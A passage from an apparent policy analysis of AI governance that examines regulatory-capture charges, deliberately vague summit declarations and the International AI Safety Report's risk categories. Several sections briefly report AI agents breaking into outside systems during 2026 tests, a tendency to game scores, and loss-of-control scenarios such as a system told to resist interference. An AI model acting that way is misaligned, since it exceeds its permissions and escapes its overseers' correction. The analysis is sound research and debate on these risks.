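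This was far from the 2024 position, and it doesn't fit the AI safety version of the charge very well. The head of a leading company was asking for binding rules, and the loudest refusal came from someone close to the president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval, and thought the companies could slow down if they liked but shouldn't ask for anything in return. When the November plan appeared, he called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

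Sacks's charge was premature under the definition that requires a policy outcome, because Amodei's plan is not law. It can still be checked as a prediction against details of the plan, such as the waiting period. Suppose Company A reaches the relevant level on 1 January and its rival B on 1 March, and each has to wait 90 days. A resumes at the start of April and B at the end of May, so A is still two months ahead. Without the rule, A could have spent January and February using its new model to build a better one, and might have ended up much further ahead. The wait therefore holds back the leader at least as much as anyone, and if a third company works in a country without the rule, A and B both lose ground to it.

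Testing and resident evaluators look more like the kind of rule Stigler described, because the cost is similar for everybody. But the plan covers only frontier developers, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model wouldn't pay, and a newcomer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Sacks has a better case against the power to block training. Officials would need expert advice to use it, and most of the experts work for the leading companies, which would then be advising on whether a competitor may proceed.

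Timnit Gebru, an unlikely supporter of Sacks's preferred remedy, also wants existing liability law to apply to AI companies. Europe is about to try something similar, with strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability works well for harms such as a wrongful dismissal, where a victim can sue and a company can pay, but badly for a disaster that would cost more than any company's assets, because a court can take only what the company has.

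Sacks also isn't a neutral judge of capture. Wei and colleagues had already observed that business figures tend to accuse others of capture when it suits them, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Investors in AI clearly stand to gain from a market without rules, just as large developers may benefit from regulation.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the ethics camp's case more carefully. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was talking about a $30 trillion market. Karpf thought Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace, even if his concern was genuine. This objection is strong against self-regulation but weaker against the November plan, which would give much of the power to government. Another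 part of the ethics camp's charge does apply to the plan, however, because it concerns the training and testing of frontier models and would do very little for someone who had just been fired by an employer's software.

On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Collusion doesn't require government help, but this charge overlaps with capture because Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, which would be a favour from the state. Altman said safety work needn't wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce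 question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

The suit raises a real problem, whatever its legal merits. A safety agreement and a cartel both involve competitors who agree to produce less, and customers lose out either way. But the subscribers would need evidence of a deal, and praising a rival's essay is not the same as making one.

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, took both the warning and the suspicion seriously. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, accepted Anthropic's warning but not "as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing". In December Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, with the United States and China on board. A rule that Washington and a few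 American companies write for everyone else could well protect their lead, but that would be much harder to arrange if China had helped to write it.

### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

Almost anyone's position on the slowdown can be explained by a selfish motive. Anthropic was ahead and might want to keep its lead, while its competitors might want time to catch up. Support for the slowdown is therefore weak evidence of self-interest, whether it comes from the leader or from the companies behind it. Better evidence has to come from what companies do when a warning goes against their own interests.

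Lobbying records would help most in judging this charge. If a company calls for mandatory testing in an essay but lobbies legislators against it, the essay is advertising. Wei and colleagues heard that such conduct was common. Birhane and colleagues note that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among the people behind campaign groups that had pledged tens of millions of dollars to "industry-friendly policies", and that OpenAI's chief executive later welcomed a slowdown. Brockman may have been acting for himself, but a voter could reasonably ask which of the two spoke for the company.

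Amodei changed his position between his 2024 letter and his 2026 essays. In that time, AI agents broke into outside systems and Anthropic took the lead in the market. His change could be an honest response to the break-ins, or it could have suited Anthropic as the market leader. Observers could tell which explanation is right if Amodei still wanted the rules after Anthropic fell behind, or if internal documents from before it took the lead showed the same concerns.

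A company can also accept terms that hurt it more than its rivals. It could let government choose the evaluators, publish results that make its own model look bad, or support liability without a cap. Sacks's test, that a worried company should slow down on its own, is too strict. A developer that stopped while its rivals carried on might only lose its place to someone less careful, so its failure to stop doesn't show that it was pretending to be worried.

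Independent agreement matters more than any of this. METR and the British institute have nothing to sell in this market, and they have reported similar dangers. If they are right, the danger is real even if every executive who mentions it is trying to raise a share price. A legislator who reads Amodei's bill therefore doesn't have to decide whether he is sincere, but she does need to ask who would advise the officials with the power to block training, and to rewrite that clause if Anthropic would.

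## The charge of strategic vagueness

Critics in both camps have complained that the summit texts are too loose to bind anyone. The charge of strategic vagueness adds that officials chose the loose wording deliberately, so that governments that disagreed could all sign and nobody could later prove that one of them had broken its commitments. The charge doesn't apply to officials who write loosely because the science is unsettled or because they are tired.

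### Vague, ambiguous or merely broad

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "catastrophic" harm, and nobody can say how many deaths make a serious harm catastrophic. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, so two people can accept the same sentence but understand it differently. A word is general if it clearly covers a wide range of things. Ministers at Seoul used general language when they called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", in the copy of their statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That phrase covers both biased hiring software and an AI-designed pathogen.

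Vagueness, ambiguity and generality are all useful to a negotiator. Two governments that disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe can both sign a vague sentence, and two that mean different things by "sovereignty" can both sign an ambiguous one. A general sentence lets a government sign because of the one risk it cares about and ignore the rest.

Deliberate vagueness is hard to prove, because officials seldom explain why they chose a loose phrase. Drafts can help if they show that negotiators replaced an exact phrase with a looser one. A missing definition can also be evidence if the drafters deleted it or had one available and didn't use it, as can signatories explaining the same words in incompatible ways at home. Even then there may be an innocent explanation, since people also change drafts to correct them.

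### How the Bletchley wording changed

The drafting history of the Bletchley Declaration is partly public. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted from a draft dated 16 October 2023, about two weeks before governments agreed the version the UK government published.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
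| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | The "most dangerous capabilities" | The "most significant capabilities" |
| Metrics for evaluating models | "Clear" | "Appropriate" |
| Making AI safe and responsible | Something people "must" do | Something people "should" do |

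The word "dangerous" appears four times in the passages Milligan and Deutsch quoted from the draft and the papers circulated with it. It doesn't appear in the Declaration at all. Nearly every change made the wording milder or harder to check, which is the pattern the charge predicts. (The exception is that "significant, even catastrophic" harm became "serious, even catastrophic" harm.)

The change to the sentence on control matters most. The draft clearly referred to machines gaining power at people's expense. The final wording, "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", covers that but also covers an airline's chatbot promising refunds the airline never meant to offer. A government that thinks AI takeover is a fantasy could therefore sign the final version and take it to mean only problems like the chatbot's.

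The change can also be defended. The October draft left out the British discussion paper's gradual route to loss of control, in which no system seeks anything, and the final wording covers it. Many experts also doubted that machines would ever seek power, so a broader phrase was arguably more accurate. The change alone doesn't show who asked for it or why. However, the drafters could have kept the original example and added the gradual route, and they instead chose a phrase that mentions neither.

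### Is a 2023 model still at the frontier?

The signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Whether GPT-4, a leading model in November 2023, still counts as frontier AI in December 2026 depends on what "today" means.

If "today" means the day of the summit, GPT-4 and every later model that is as good will always count, including small ones that cost almost nothing to run. If "today" means the day someone reads the definition, GPT-4 stopped counting long ago. Officials probably meant the second, since they wrote elsewhere in the Declaration about capabilities that "continue to increase". But "exceed" makes more sense with a fixed date, because a model can exceed the most advanced models of its own day only at the moment it overtakes them.

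If the definition of frontier AI is tied to a fixed date, the special concern about it would by now apply to a large share of all chatbots. If the date moves, a model can leave the frontier without becoming less dangerous. If GPT-4 made attacks slightly easier in 2023, as the Bletchley roundtable on misuse thought, it still does now that better models have appeared. The moving definition is also vague about which models qualify. The best open models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, and nobody has said whether that is close enough to "match".

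The vague wording was probably an accident. No government gained much from it in 2023, and drafters in a hurry don't usually consider how a sentence will read three years later. A number, such as the amount of computing used in training, would have been clearer, though one chosen in 2023 would also have become dated.

In the October draft, the same sentence extended the frontier to narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities". The final version changed this to "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A biased credit-scoring program is specific, narrow and harmful, so the softer wording covers, at least on paper, systems that the AI ethics camp accused the drafters of leaving out. Any government could still exclude them by judging them not "relevant".

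### Could anyone break the Declaration?

A promise is worth less when a breach is harder to detect. The signatories used "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, and "appropriate" in some other form four more times. The table covers what would count as a breach of those five clauses and two others.

| Undertaking | Possible breach | Could an outsider tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify risks, "where appropriate" | A government never classifies any | No. Signatories wrote only that their approach "could include" this |
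| Cooperate on principles and codes of conduct, "where appropriate" | It refuses to join any code | No. They only "note the relevance" of such cooperation |
| Cooperate on frontier risks and "as appropriate act" | It does nothing after a serious incident | Not for inaction. Leaving all joint work would be visible |
| Involve a broad range of partners, "as appropriate" | It shuts critics out of a meeting | No. Cooperation need only "endeavour" to involve them |
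| Build risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate" | It has no policy on frontier AI | Perhaps, but there is no deadline |
| Support an international research network | It gives the network nothing | Perhaps, but nobody fixed an amount |
| Meet again in 2024 | No meeting takes place | Yes |

The only commitment with a date was the meeting, and the signatories merely said they looked forward to it. They met in Seoul in May 2024.

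The American position at New Delhi shows how much room the Bletchley Declaration leaves. The United States had resolved at Bletchley to work with others on AI's risks through international forums, but in February 2026 the head of its delegation totally rejected global governance of AI. An American official could defend this apparent breach without contradicting the Declaration, by arguing that cooperation isn't governance, that the United States was cooperating at that summit, and that it would act on frontier risks whenever appropriate.

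Still, the signatories didn't need loose wording to avoid legal duties. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission described the statement from Paris, two summits later, as a "non-binding instrument" in November 2024, before the Commission had authority to negotiate one. The word "appropriate" therefore gives a government a smaller benefit than legal protection, by making the government harder for critics to embarrass.

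### Five key words after Bletchley

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to AI safety in the four main declarations: 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. For Bletchley and Paris, the figures match the number of times "safe" and "safety" appear. The drop is real, but the Paris count overstates the attention to safety in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). One use there is part of the Bletchley summit's name, and another is in "Trust and Safety", the technology industry's term for removing harmful content.

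Negotiators at New Delhi deliberately took out the word "safety". The Indian organisers had set up a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI", listed on the India AI Impact Summit's *About the Summit* page. According to Singh and colleagues, the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the heading is "Secure and Trusted AI" and the store is the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group, a consultancy, thinks outside pressure softened parts of the text, but its *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) doesn't name the source. Both new names were already in the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, so the change came before the summit opened.

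Governments called for trustworthy AI at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi without defining the term. The New Delhi heading uses "trusted" instead. A trustworthy system deserves people's trust, while a trusted system has it, deservedly or not. Many people have trusted a chatbot that was wrong, and a government could use advertising to make AI more trusted without improving the systems.

At Bletchley, "**inclusive**" mostly described who would take part in research and discussion. The Indian organisers wanted systems designed to accommodate the "needs, identities, and experiences of all users". American officials had reportedly disliked the Paris references to inclusivity and diversity. The word is absent from the New Delhi declaration, where "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". Access is a clearer but weaker requirement, because everyone can have access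 to a program that discriminates. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) nevertheless lists "inclusive AI" among the declaration's themes.

The Bletchley signatories used "impact" for something that might need fixing when they welcomed efforts to "examine and address the potential impact of AI systems". By New Delhi, the word was the name of the summit and meant something to increase. On their page, the organisers promise to "amplify the positive impact of AI", though they also mention lost jobs and worsening bias, which the New Delhi declaration leaves out.

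The use of "sovereignty" is the best evidence that signatories read one word differently. IAPS found that at New Delhi "definitional ambiguity masked substantive differences" over AI sovereignty. India used the term to mean building AI at home, France to mean independence from concentrated technological power, and the United States to mean a country running American chips and models under local control.

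Suppose a small country buys an American model and runs it in its own data centre. It has sovereign AI by the American definition, but not by the Indian one, because it built nothing. By the French definition, the answer depends on whether it could switch to another supplier. All three governments endorsed a declaration that calls for cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". That phrase is an old diplomatic formula about not interfering in other countries' affairs, and the three meanings come from the speeches around the declaration, so the drafters may not have created the ambiguity. But they knew the word was in dispute that week and left it undefined.

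### What each camp objects to

The AI ethics camp complains that the word "safety" gives harmful systems a good reputation. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, asks in *AI Safety* what the phrase could mean. It might mean that software works as its makers expect, which is ordinary quality control, that it also resists hackers, or that using it has no visible undesirable effects.

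He tests these meanings on a case in which an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that track gender or race. The program may have no bug, because nobody told it to look for such patterns, and nobody has hacked it. If it gives no reasons for its decisions, the harm isn't visible either. The employer could therefore call the system safe under any of the three meanings. Deepak P. concludes that talk of safety without a duty of openness could give discriminatory AI a "veneer of safety".

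The British government's introduction to the summit defined safety in a way that would have covered this case, since it included economic and psychological harm to a single person. Although this definition was available, the signatories used "safe" or "safety" 15 times in the Declaration without defining either. However, Deepak P. names no company that has sold a discriminatory product under the label, so the veneer is a plausible danger that has not yet been observed. Khlaaf and West's charge of "safety revisionism" concerns the same word, but they blame companies and safety organisations more than diplomats.

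AI safety campaigners worry less about the label than about verbs such as "note" and "recognise", which never require governments to limit dangerous development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, said in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, straight after the summit, that the test would be "concrete governance steps". He wanted the Seoul summit to agree on international standards and monitoring, and on which standards countries could set for themselves.

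Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes an early draft of the Paris summit statement in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement they merely "note" those commitments. The monitoring commitment would have made a practical difference, because governments would have had to keep track of the several companies that still hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

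The ethics camp also lost wording at Paris. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reports that earlier drafts had been more ambitious on human rights, job protection and the environment. The drafts don't form a neat sequence, though. In the version that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January, governments "take notes of efforts" in other forums. A copy that the Council of the EU sent to member governments on 7 February has them working "towards a mapping" of AI governance, which is slightly more definite, but in the published statement they are taking notes again. Inferring intent from such changes requires knowing which draft came first, and the cover dates aren't enough to establish that.

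An exact definition of safety would also have forced officials to choose between the camps. If the definition included job applicants rejected by biased software, most of a safety institute's work might concern ordinary software. If it excluded them, officials would have put in writing that the ethics camp's concerns belonged under another heading. Leaving the term undefined let officials avoid that argument in 2023, but the British government faced it in 2025 when it removed bias from its institute's remit.

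### The diplomatic defence

Diplomats call this kind of vagueness constructive ambiguity. Governments that can't agree on precise wording accept looser wording, keep talking, and make it more precise when they trust each other more. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the Bletchley Declaration and described this as natural in "a compromise between frenemies and outright rivals". The United States and China both signed it, and at least one of them would almost certainly have refused if the text had set fixed limits on training.

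Some of the benefits attributed to the summit did not require exact wording. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that the trust built before and during the summit was arguably as important as the commitments. Many of the ministers who came were the first in their countries to hold a post in digital policy, and the summit gave them a chance to meet. Singh and colleagues also credit the summit with a "Bletchley effect", in which several governments set up safety institutes.

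Summit hosts have tended to present their texts as evidence of consensus. The UK government's chair's summary described the Bletchley Declaration as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Two years later, an Indian ministry called the New Delhi text "a broad-based global consensus", as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports. If the signatures were possible only because the wording was ambiguous, they are poor evidence of consensus. A government that defends loose wording as a way to start talks will find it hard to present the same wording as proof of agreement.

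Britain's own record makes the defence look selective. It refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. In BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has less practical clarity on governance than the Paris statement. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. As DFRLab points out, the New Delhi text mentions neither.

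Loose wording doesn't always get a government to sign, either. RUSI cites a *Times* report that the United States had insisted the Paris statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the UN. The published statement covers energy and the UN but not existential risk. If the French hosts left that out to please Washington, it didn't work, because the United States still didn't sign.

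### Did the wording become more exact?

If constructive ambiguity works as its defenders say, later texts should be more precise than earlier ones, and the same rivals should still sign them.

| Text | United States | China | Most exact undertaking on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | To meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | To aim for proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
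| Paris statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | To keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | To develop a common framework for testing frontier models |

The best evidence for the defence is that the wording became more exact within seven months, at Seoul, but China had dropped out by then. Both texts that the two rivals signed are very loose, and the later one is looser. The Bletchley signatories called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" an "especially urgent" task. At New Delhi, governments appear to have reused that sentence without the urgency or the mention of risks, writing that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

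The New Delhi declaration is precise only about imposing no obligations. Though short, it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. DGA Group describes the result as a broad alignment on spreading AI's benefits, which may be what most signatories wanted. But it doesn't advance the agreement on frontier risks that Bletchley was supposed to leave room for.

Five texts are too few to prove that loose wording caused this. The hosts had different aims, and the United States changed presidents between Seoul and Paris. A more exact Bletchley text might have fared no better, since the Seoul thresholds, the most exact promise in the series, also lapsed. But critics could see that this promise had lapsed, and Transformer quoted it, with its deadline, against the governments that had made it. That would not have been possible with a clause that ends "as appropriate".

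Officials could therefore get some of the benefit of precision without much diplomatic difficulty. When governments meet in Geneva in June 2027, they could keep all the general language that Washington and Beijing need and add one task with a date, such as publishing, by the end of that year, what each safety institute tests for. The commitment wouldn't be binding, but a government that missed the date couldn't claim to have met it.

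## Where each camp's concerns fall in the official risk categories

The International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. These categories are the closest thing governments have to common headings, which they would need if they promised in Geneva to publish what their safety institutes test for. The categories sort harms by how they begin, but the ethics camp cares more about who chose to use a system and who got hurt, and the safety camp cares more about how bad the harm could get and whether anyone could undo it.

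### From thirteen risks to eight

Yoshua Bengio's team described 13 risks in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A year later, Bengio and colleagues described eight.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
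| Malfunction | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risk | Jobs; the global research divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

The 2026 edition keeps all four kinds of malicious use but drops the headings for bias and for every systemic risk except jobs. Its footnote on what the team left out doesn't mention market concentration, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power".

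The ethics camp holds that the best-documented harms should come first. The team's preference for the frontier nearly reverses that rule, because a harm can now lose its place when researchers have documented it well. The team didn't apply its preference strictly, since it kept harms from AI-generated media while saying the evidence for them is now robust. It cut bias even though it had reported in the 2025 edition that nobody knew how to measure bias in general or tell when a developer had reduced it enough. The best defence of cutting bias is that better models make convincing fakes easier to produce, whereas models far from the frontier can also be biased.

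The safety camp also lost coverage of some of its concerns. Under copyright, the 2025 team had warned that legal uncertainty was making companies more secretive about their training data, which made outside safety research harder. Under market concentration, it had warned that if hospitals and banks relied on the same few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them all at once.

The timing of the 2026 edition is weak evidence for a critic who suspects security capture. Planning began in February 2025, the same month Britain removed bias from the remit of its AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and their senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake and Arvind Narayanan, who are all known for taking present harms seriously.

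### Is bias a malfunction?

A week after the 2025 edition came out, Dobbe (2025) complained in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that its writers hadn't explained how they chose their list of risks. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and rules together produce accidents.

He mainly objected that the writers equated safety with a model's reliability. A very accurate face recognition system can reliably help a government persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast needn't endanger a flight, because pilots train for sudden changes and get new measurements on the way. Dobbe also disliked the phrase "unintended harm", because developers can foresee the harm once they know how a model tends to fail. He thought that writing about users' intentions could shift the blame onto people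 who couldn't prevent the harm. Bengio's team later listed Dobbe as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, but kept "malfunction" as a category.

The safety camp has a different reason to dislike the word "malfunction", because it puts permanent loss of control over AI in the same category as a chatbot's bad advice. The word also doesn't fit every route to loss of control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes how someone could instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, and a system that did so would be working as instructed.

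### Four test cases

The table places four cases under the headings that seem to fit best. The welfare case is included on the assumption that the agency built its software on a general-purpose model. Both editions cover only general-purpose models, so a purpose-built fraud detector would fall outside them, although the 2025 team cited narrow systems as examples of bias.

| Case | 2025 heading | 2026 heading | Where else it could fall |
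| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A welfare algorithm wrongly accuses claimants | Bias | Reliability | Human autonomy, if officials stop checking |
| A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Reliability, if the model's safeguards failed |
| An agent enters an outside company's system during a test | Reliability | Reliability | Cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Public decisions pass slowly to AI | Loss of control | Human autonomy, in part | Jobs |

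Suppose a welfare agency uses software to score 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants, or 4,950 people. About 85% of the people it flags are innocent, but it may be performing exactly as the supplier promised. Much of the harm depends on what the agency does next. Thousands of honest people lose their income if it stops payments at once, but most of them lose nothing if an official checks each file first. An investigator who classifies the case under bias or reliability will examine the software, and may never ask why the agency acted on flags that it knew would usually be wrong.

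Checking by officials can also fail. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A busy benefits officer is in a similar position. Bengio and colleagues discuss this under human autonomy, but the autonomy at stake there is the officer's, while the claimant loses the money.

**The criminal** is the easiest case to place, and both camps can accept the placement, but it leaves out the developer's part. If the criminal used prompts to get past a model's safeguards, the safeguards failed. If the developer had published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the criminal could have removed the safeguards more easily, and the developer can't recall the model. The 2025 team discussed such releases in its chapter on risks, and the 2026 team moved them to the chapter on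 managing risks. In both cases, the decision to publish falls outside the three categories, much like the welfare agency's decision to act on a flag.

The break-ins of 2026, carried out by an AI agent during a test, were cyberattacks without a malicious user, so they fit poorly under "malicious use". They also fall short of the report's strict definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues treat lesser misbehaviour as a reliability problem, which puts the break-ins in the same category as invented facts and faulty code. A ministry that counted incidents under these headings would record none for loss of control until one had become extremely costly or impossible to reverse. That would be too late for a warning, which is the safety camp's best argument against the categories.

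The team's analysis is more useful here than its heading. According to the team, loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The break-ins are evidence about all three conditions: skill at hacking, a tendency to game scores, and accidental access to the internet. An official who recorded incidents by condition would notice when the conditions were starting to occur together.

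In 2025 Bengio's team called the slow transfer of control to AI "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems that are too fast, too opaque or too well trusted. The 2026 team put this in a footnote and referred readers to the section on human autonomy, where it is "partly discussed". Much of that section is about individuals, including a study which found that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

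A council could let AI decide housing applications, then school places, then planning permission. Even if every system worked and residents could still think as well as before, they would no longer have an official who could explain a decision and reverse it. The 2026 edition has no heading for this loss. The British discussion paper of 2023 put this gradual route under loss of control, alongside the sudden one, and both camps have good reason to want it back there.

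### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who belonged to the 2026 edition's writing group, thinks gradual harms could end as badly as a sudden catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, the more familiar scenario, a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or irreversible decline. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

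In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and discriminatory profiling is routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The ethics camp already studies most of the harms that come before the blackout.

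The argument depends on how these harms combine. In an invented example, a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of failing to recover from such a blackout. If distrust, unemployment and surveillance each multiply that chance by five, it rises to 12.5%. If each multiplies it by only 1.1, it rises to about 0.13%, so the present harms hardly matter. Nobody has measured these multipliers, and the simulations Kasirzadeh suggests would need them as inputs.

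Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This shows that a collapse could spread, but not that it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She considers the complexity realistic and wants regulators to monitor for critical thresholds, as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But she doesn't say where the thresholds lie, and without them almost any harm could count as a step towards disaster.

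Her scenario also needs a huge cyberattack to set off the collapse. Security agencies already worry about attacks on power grids, so a sceptic could say that the attack is the main cause. The ethics camp also might not want this kind of support, because a wrongly accused claimant deserves a remedy whether or not the accusation brings civilisation closer to collapse. If officials ranked harms by their contribution to catastrophe, the claimant's would probably come near the bottom.

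Still, the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk helps in deciding who should monitor each. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI for decisive risk, and a network of data-sharing sector regulators for accumulative risk. A housing regulator and a banking regulator might each see a small problem that looks serious only when they combine their data. Sharing data is worthwhile even if the chance of collapse is tiny.

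### Proposals to join the two agendas

Several researchers have tried to bring the camps together by widening what "AI safety" means. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023 before the Bletchley summit, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They argued that "only a sociotechnical approach", meaning one that studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. They also wrote that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

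In the welfare case, a technical researcher would try to lower the 5% error rate, while a sociotechnical one would also look at the agency's rules for stopping payments. The sociotechnical approach also suits the agent in a test, because someone connected that agent to the internet and someone failed to notice what it did. It also matters who takes part in safety work. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, participants at a workshop that Lazar helped organise discussed the absence of community advocacy groups from much of this work.

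*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that any effort to prevent harm from AI belongs to the field and should be judged on its merits, whether it concerns bias, privacy or extinction. This removes an arbitrary boundary but provides no way to compare the merits, which is what the camps have been arguing about. The more modest *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the groups, finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes they want, and proposes areas for joint research.

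Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for evidence that the field was already broad. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They finished searching on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

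The largest group of papers dealt with "noise and outliers", where a model fails because its data contain errors or unusual cases. The next largest group covered a lack of monitoring, including privacy violations and models that nobody can interpret. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, though work on misaligned goals also appeared in a larger group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and that the field should welcome people who aren't worried about extinction.

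The review is good evidence that academics who publish on AI safety mostly work on concrete problems. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole because, as the authors acknowledge, they largely left out company research, unreviewed papers and online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Searching for "robust" will also turn up many papers about noisy data. The breadth they found also differs somewhat from what the ethics camp wants. They excluded papers that were too specific to one application, which could easily rule out a study of one country's welfare software. And a model that copes well with noisy data can still help an employer dismiss people unfairly.

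Others don't want a joint agenda. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund said that treating extinction and the diversity of generated images as one subject is a "purposeful confusion of terms". His image example is trivial, and a false accusation of fraud would have been harder to dismiss. But he has a point about the label, since a government could claim to be working on "AI safety" while ignoring either half of it.

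In the ethics camp, Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was uneasy about Kamala Harris's speech during the Bletchley summit. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen noted that Harris had included present harms but had still framed policy around "safe AI". A wider definition of safety might put the ethics camp's concerns on the agenda without changing who sets it.

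### What both camps want, and where a government has to choose

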